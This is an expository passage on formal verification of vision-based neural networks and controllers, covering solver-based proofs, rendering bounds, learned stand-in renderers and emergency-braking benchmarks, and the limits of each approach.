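Girard-Satabin and colleagues tried this on their toy task, in which a network should raise an alert if any one-pixel obstacle lies in the bottom half of a black-and-white image. Each network had two hidden layers, the first with about half as many units as the image has pixels and the second with about a quarter. The tool ONNX2SMT translated each trained network into formulas, and the researchers added the property by hand. Four general-purpose solvers then had an hour to find an image with an obstacle in the bottom half for which the network raised no alert.

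| Image size | z3 | CVC4 | Yices | COLIBRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 0.04 s | 0.08 s | timed out | no answer |
| 5 × 5 | 30.2 s | 61.2 s | timed out | timed out |
| 7 × 7 | 434 s | timed out | timed out | timed out |

The solver z3 proved at all three sizes that the network misses no obstacle, although the two larger networks had trained on only 500 images each.

A proof is hardly necessary at the smallest image size, because there are only 512 possible images and a computer can run the network on all of them in an instant. For the largest size, the researchers count 19,650 possible images, those with at most three obstacles, which a computer could also check quickly. But the only constraint they describe for the solver is that each pixel is 0 or 1. This allows 2⁴⁹ images, about 560 trillion, which is far too many to check one by one.

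The task avoids the hardest part of the problem, which is describing a renderer to the solver. Each pixel is a possible obstacle position, so the image is already the list of settings. The network's output is a single decision, whether to raise an alert. The researchers planned to check for both missed obstacles and false alarms, but they report results only for missed obstacles. A network that raises an alert for every image also misses no obstacles, so the proved property alone doesn't show that this network recovered even the one bit its task requires.

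### Bounding the error for every camera position

A proof much closer to the *CAMUS* requirement comes from Yang and Rinard (2019), in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*. Their network receives a 32 by 32 pixel grey image of a road and outputs two settings of the camera, its sideways offset from the centre line and its viewing angle. Everything else in the scene is fixed. Their method, Tiler, has four steps:

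1. Divide the range of settings into small cells.
2. For each cell, compute the lowest and highest brightness that each pixel can have.
3. Compute the lowest and highest output that the network can give for any image within those limits.
4. Compare these outputs with the settings in the cell.

If the offsets in a cell run from l to u and the outputs from l′ to u′, the error in that cell is at most

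max(u′ − l, u − l′).

For example, if the offsets run from 10 to 10.1 and the outputs from 9.8 to 10.4, the error is at most 0.4. Even a perfect network gets a bound of 0.1, the width of the cell, because the method doesn't match each output to its offset.

The second step works because this renderer is simple. For each pixel below the horizon, it follows one ray to the road. The road's brightness at that point depends only on how far to the side the ray lands. As the camera moves within a cell, the landing point covers an interval, and the darkest and brightest values in that interval are the limits on the pixel's brightness.

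Yang and Rinard used 960,000 cells, and the computation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. If one unit is about five centimetres, as they suggest, the offset varies over four metres and the network's error never exceeds 63 centimetres. The angle varies over 120 degrees, and the error in it never exceeds 7.1 degrees. For 99% of the settings, the bound on the offset error is at most 13 centimetres. The largest errors they found by sampling were 46 centimetres and 4.1 degrees, so the bounds are fairly tight.

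By the tolerance lemma, a small bound also shows that the image determines the settings to that accuracy.

The time required grows quickly with the number of parameters. Adding the camera's height in 1,000 steps would multiply the number of cells by 1,000 and increase the time from 15 hours to about 20 months. Larger cells reduce the total time only up to a point. In the experiments, cells wider than 0.2 increased it, because more units could be either on or off within each cell, which made each cell much harder to solve.

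### Writing a renderer as formulas

In a realistic renderer, one object can hide another, so a tiny camera movement can change a pixel abruptly. Girard-Satabin and colleagues leave encoding such a simulator to future work. They expect it to be difficult because the solver needs enough detail about the simulator's inner workings to simplify the problem.

*Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) computes a lower and an upper limit for the colour of every pixel over a given range of camera positions. It does this for a modern kind of renderer that represents a scene as a cloud of coloured, partly transparent blobs, projects them onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends them. Several blobs might be in front, depending on where the camera is. If the method allowed for every possible order, adding up their colours could push the upper limit to white. The researchers therefore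 replaced the sorting with a separate test for each pair of blobs, which checks only whether one is in front of the other.

The method handles scenes with more than 750,000 blobs, but the limits can be loose. For a toy bulldozer and camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres, it took 45 minutes to bound an image of 80 by 80 pixels. The average gap between the two limits was 0.85, while the colours in sampled images varied by only 0.31. On this scale, black and white are 1.73 apart. For a camera rotation of about 0.06 degrees in an airport scene, the gap was 0.40, twenty times the variation in the samples. Dividing the camera range into smaller pieces tightens the limits but takes longer. Li and colleagues did not verify a perception network. To pass a check with such loose limits, a network would have to be right on many images that no camera position can produce, so a good network could easily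 fail.

Simpler scenes allow a full proof. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, treat an image as a set of cut-outs that slide or rotate over a background. Each cut-out has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. With one object, each pixel is

(1 − α) × background + α × object.

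The product lets an object hide whatever is behind it, which a sum of separate contributions cannot do. The method bounds each moving cut-out, then the blended picture, then the controller's action, and finally the system's next state.

Estornell and colleagues tested the method on three standard control problems: a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, and a two-jointed arm. For 100-by-100-pixel colour images, computing bounds on the image took 4 to 26 seconds. The resulting limits on future states are guaranteed for these simulated scenes, though they widen with every time step. The method requires a scene that splits into separate objects with simple movements. A signpost seen from a passing car might nearly qualify, but a walking pedestrian doesn't, because their shape changes with every step.

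### Replacing the renderer with a learned one

Several groups train a neural network to imitate the renderer, because a network is easier to translate into formulas than a graphics engine. The solver then receives a single large network that renders the image and interprets it.

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this to an aircraft taxiing along a runway. They reduced 10,000 flight simulator images to 8 by 16 grey pixels and used them to train a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from the originals. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and two numbers for everything else that varies, such as which part of the dashed centre line is in view.

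The researchers divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a solver found the range of possible steering commands, and they used these ranges to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting positions, except near the edge when pointing outwards. If it starts on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it settles near the centre within 16 seconds. These guarantees cover every image the generator can draw, but not every image the flight simulator can.

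Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, used a different kind of generator, trained on 80 by 64 pixel images from CARLA. One network compresses each image into eight numbers, and a decoder network redraws the image from them. The solver checks the decoder and the steering network together over a region of these eight numbers. Most checks took less than a second, about a tenth of the time the solver needed to work on the pixels directly. Both steering networks they tested passed all five checks on clean images, but some checks failed when the images varied in brightness or blur.

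The checks are impressively fast but prove little about perception. The eight numbers are features the network learned, not the simulator's settings, so no check compares an estimate with a true position. The formal definition also takes the region for right turns from images on which the steering network itself turns right. A network that turned right at every left-hand bend would therefore have those bends in its right-turn region and could still pass. The result applies to the original images only if redrawing them barely changes the steering. Parameshwaran and Wang measure this change but don't prove a limit on it.

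### Emergency braking

The largest results concern a car approaching a stationary obstacle. A network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a camera image, and a controller uses this estimate and the car's true speed to decide how hard to brake. The question is whether the car stops in time from every distance up to 60 metres and every speed up to 30 metres per second. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) divides these combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells and replaces the camera with a GAN that generates small grey images.

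Cai and colleagues' first attempt could not prove any cell safe, not even for a car that was almost stationary 60 metres away. The method rounded its result to whole cells after every control step of 0.05 seconds. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second might cross into the next cell during a step, so the method allowed for every position in that cell, including the edge nearest the obstacle. After a hundred steps, it could not rule out that the car had covered 60 metres in five seconds. Cai and colleagues reduced the problem by joining three control steps into one large network and rounding only after the third. This proved 2,669 cells safe but left 3,868 undecided. Running the controller five times a second instead of twenty reduced the number of rounding steps and left only 3.5% of the cells undecided, though it made the braking slightly worse.

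In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) decided all the remaining cells. They also worked backwards from a collision to find which states could lead to one, which settled more than half of the cells they proved safe.

| Study and stand-in for the camera | Safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
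| Cai and colleagues, grey GAN | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, grey GAN | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Akinwande and colleagues, colour world model | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

(GPU-hours are hours of computing on one graphics processor. Nearly all of the undecided cells in the last row are ones that the researchers have not yet analysed.)

Most of the crashes happen because the car cannot brake in time, not because of perception errors. At full braking, this car decelerates at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about 57 metres to stop from top speed. In about 32% of the range of distances and speeds, it would hit the obstacle even if it knew the distance exactly. Cells with a crash make up about 35% of the grid, partly because one failing state marks a whole cell.

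The colour world model in the last row is a small network that draws an image from the car's state and the height of the sun. Its extra input has a physical meaning, so the researchers can say which conditions a proof covers: every height of the sun from the horizon to directly overhead. In a GAN, by contrast, a range of values for the extra inputs corresponds to no clear range of conditions. The world model also reproduced CARLA images better. On a score of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, it reached 0.823, compared with 0.489 for an earlier colour GAN and 0.449 for the grey GAN in the table. The only benchmark with a complete answer thus uses the least faithful images. (The GANs' training images are not public, so they may have come from somewhat different scenes.)

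A more accurate perception network can be harder to verify. Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks for estimating distance, each with a budget of 10 GPU-hours. They could prove 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network, which had an average error of 38 centimetres, but only 10 with a larger attention-based network, which had an average error of 17 centimetres. A developer who needs a proof may therefore have to choose a network that recovers distance less accurately.

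### Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

A developer who searches for failures instead of seeking a proof can use the real renderer, because a search only has to run it. Scenic, a language from 2019, lets a developer write a short program describing a family of scenes, such as those with a pedestrian 5 to 30 metres ahead on either kerb. VerifAI, a toolkit that Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues presented the same year, draws scenes from such a description and runs the whole system on each one. It can score how close each run came to breaking a requirement and use the scores to choose the next scenes.

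Such a search can find failures but cannot show that there are none. In the braking benchmark, Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in every cell and found crashes in 3,463 cells. Akinwande and colleagues also sampled densely and found a crash in one more. Akinwande and colleagues search before attempting a proof, because trying to prove a cell safe wastes time when a quick search can find a crash in it.

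Random sampling can also give a statistical guarantee. If a model passes all of 3,000 random scenes, its failure rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, because at a rate of 0.1% the chance of 3,000 passes in a row is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. But if only 0.05% of scenes show a child at night, the model could fail on all of those and still have a failure rate below 0.1%.

Statistical models of perception error use test results in another way. They replace the renderer and the perception network together with a simple rule, such as

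estimated distance = true distance + random error,

and take the distribution of the error from tests. The developer can then calculate the probability of a crash without analysing any images. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of half a metre, and the car brakes too late only if its estimate is at least two metres too long for ten frames in a row. The chance of this in one frame is about 0.003%. If the errors in different frames were independent, ten in a row would practically never happen. But if low sun causes the error, it probably affects all ten frames, and the real chance could be close to that for a single frame. The result therefore depends on how well the model describes when errors occur and how long they last.

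### What a proof implies about the inner layers

A proof that p(g(s)) is always within ε of s also shows that any two settings more than 2ε apart must produce different activations at every layer, as with the tolerance on steering errors. In Yang and Rinard's network, this applies to any two images whose camera offsets differ by more than 1.27 metres. Unlike a probe's R², the result holds for every such pair within the verified range.

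For most layers, a linear probe shows only that the information is present. The last hidden layer is different because the network's output, a weighted sum of that layer's activations, is itself a linear probe. The proof gives the worst-case error of that output.

Proofs about behaviour imply less. The taxiing network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and the steering angle is

−0.74 × position − 0.44 × heading.

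If the position estimate is 0.44 too high and the heading estimate is 0.74 too low, the errors cancel and the steering is still exactly right. So a proof that the aircraft stays on the runway doesn't show that the model estimates either setting accurately.

A developer who wants a guarantee about an end-to-end model's inner layers could verify a probe. The layers up to the probe and the probe itself together form a small network that estimates the pedestrian's distance. A solver could search for the scene where this estimate is furthest from the truth, as for a perception module. This would replace the probe's average error with a worst-case error, but the developer would still need an intervention to show that the model uses the distance.

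### When the stand-in renderer is wrong

A proof carries over from the stand-in to the original renderer if the stand-in covers every image that the original can produce. Covering too many images is safe, although it makes the proof harder. Li and colleagues compute limits that, by construction, cover every image from the renderer they analyse. Learned generators have no such guarantee. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal result connects their world model to the camera.

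A small mismatch would be tolerable if someone could bound it. Suppose the stand-in's image never differs from the original by more than η, and a change of η in the image never changes the perception module's estimate by more than Lη. The error on the original images is then at most

ε + Lη.

If ε is half a metre, η is 0.2 and L is 5 metres per unit of image difference, the guarantee weakens from 0.5 to 1.5 metres. But η has to hold for every setting, and researchers measure the mismatch only on a sample of images. For a large network, any L that researchers can prove may also be too high for the bound to be useful.

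Katz and colleagues trained two simplified generators as stand-ins, and one of them produced only the stretches of runway between the painted dashes of the centre line. A proof based on this generator would have left out every image with a dash in full view, and the solver would have given no warning. When they measured the distance from each training image to the closest image each generator could produce, the faulty generator scored clearly worse. However, this test can reveal a gap only if the training images include the missing scenes.
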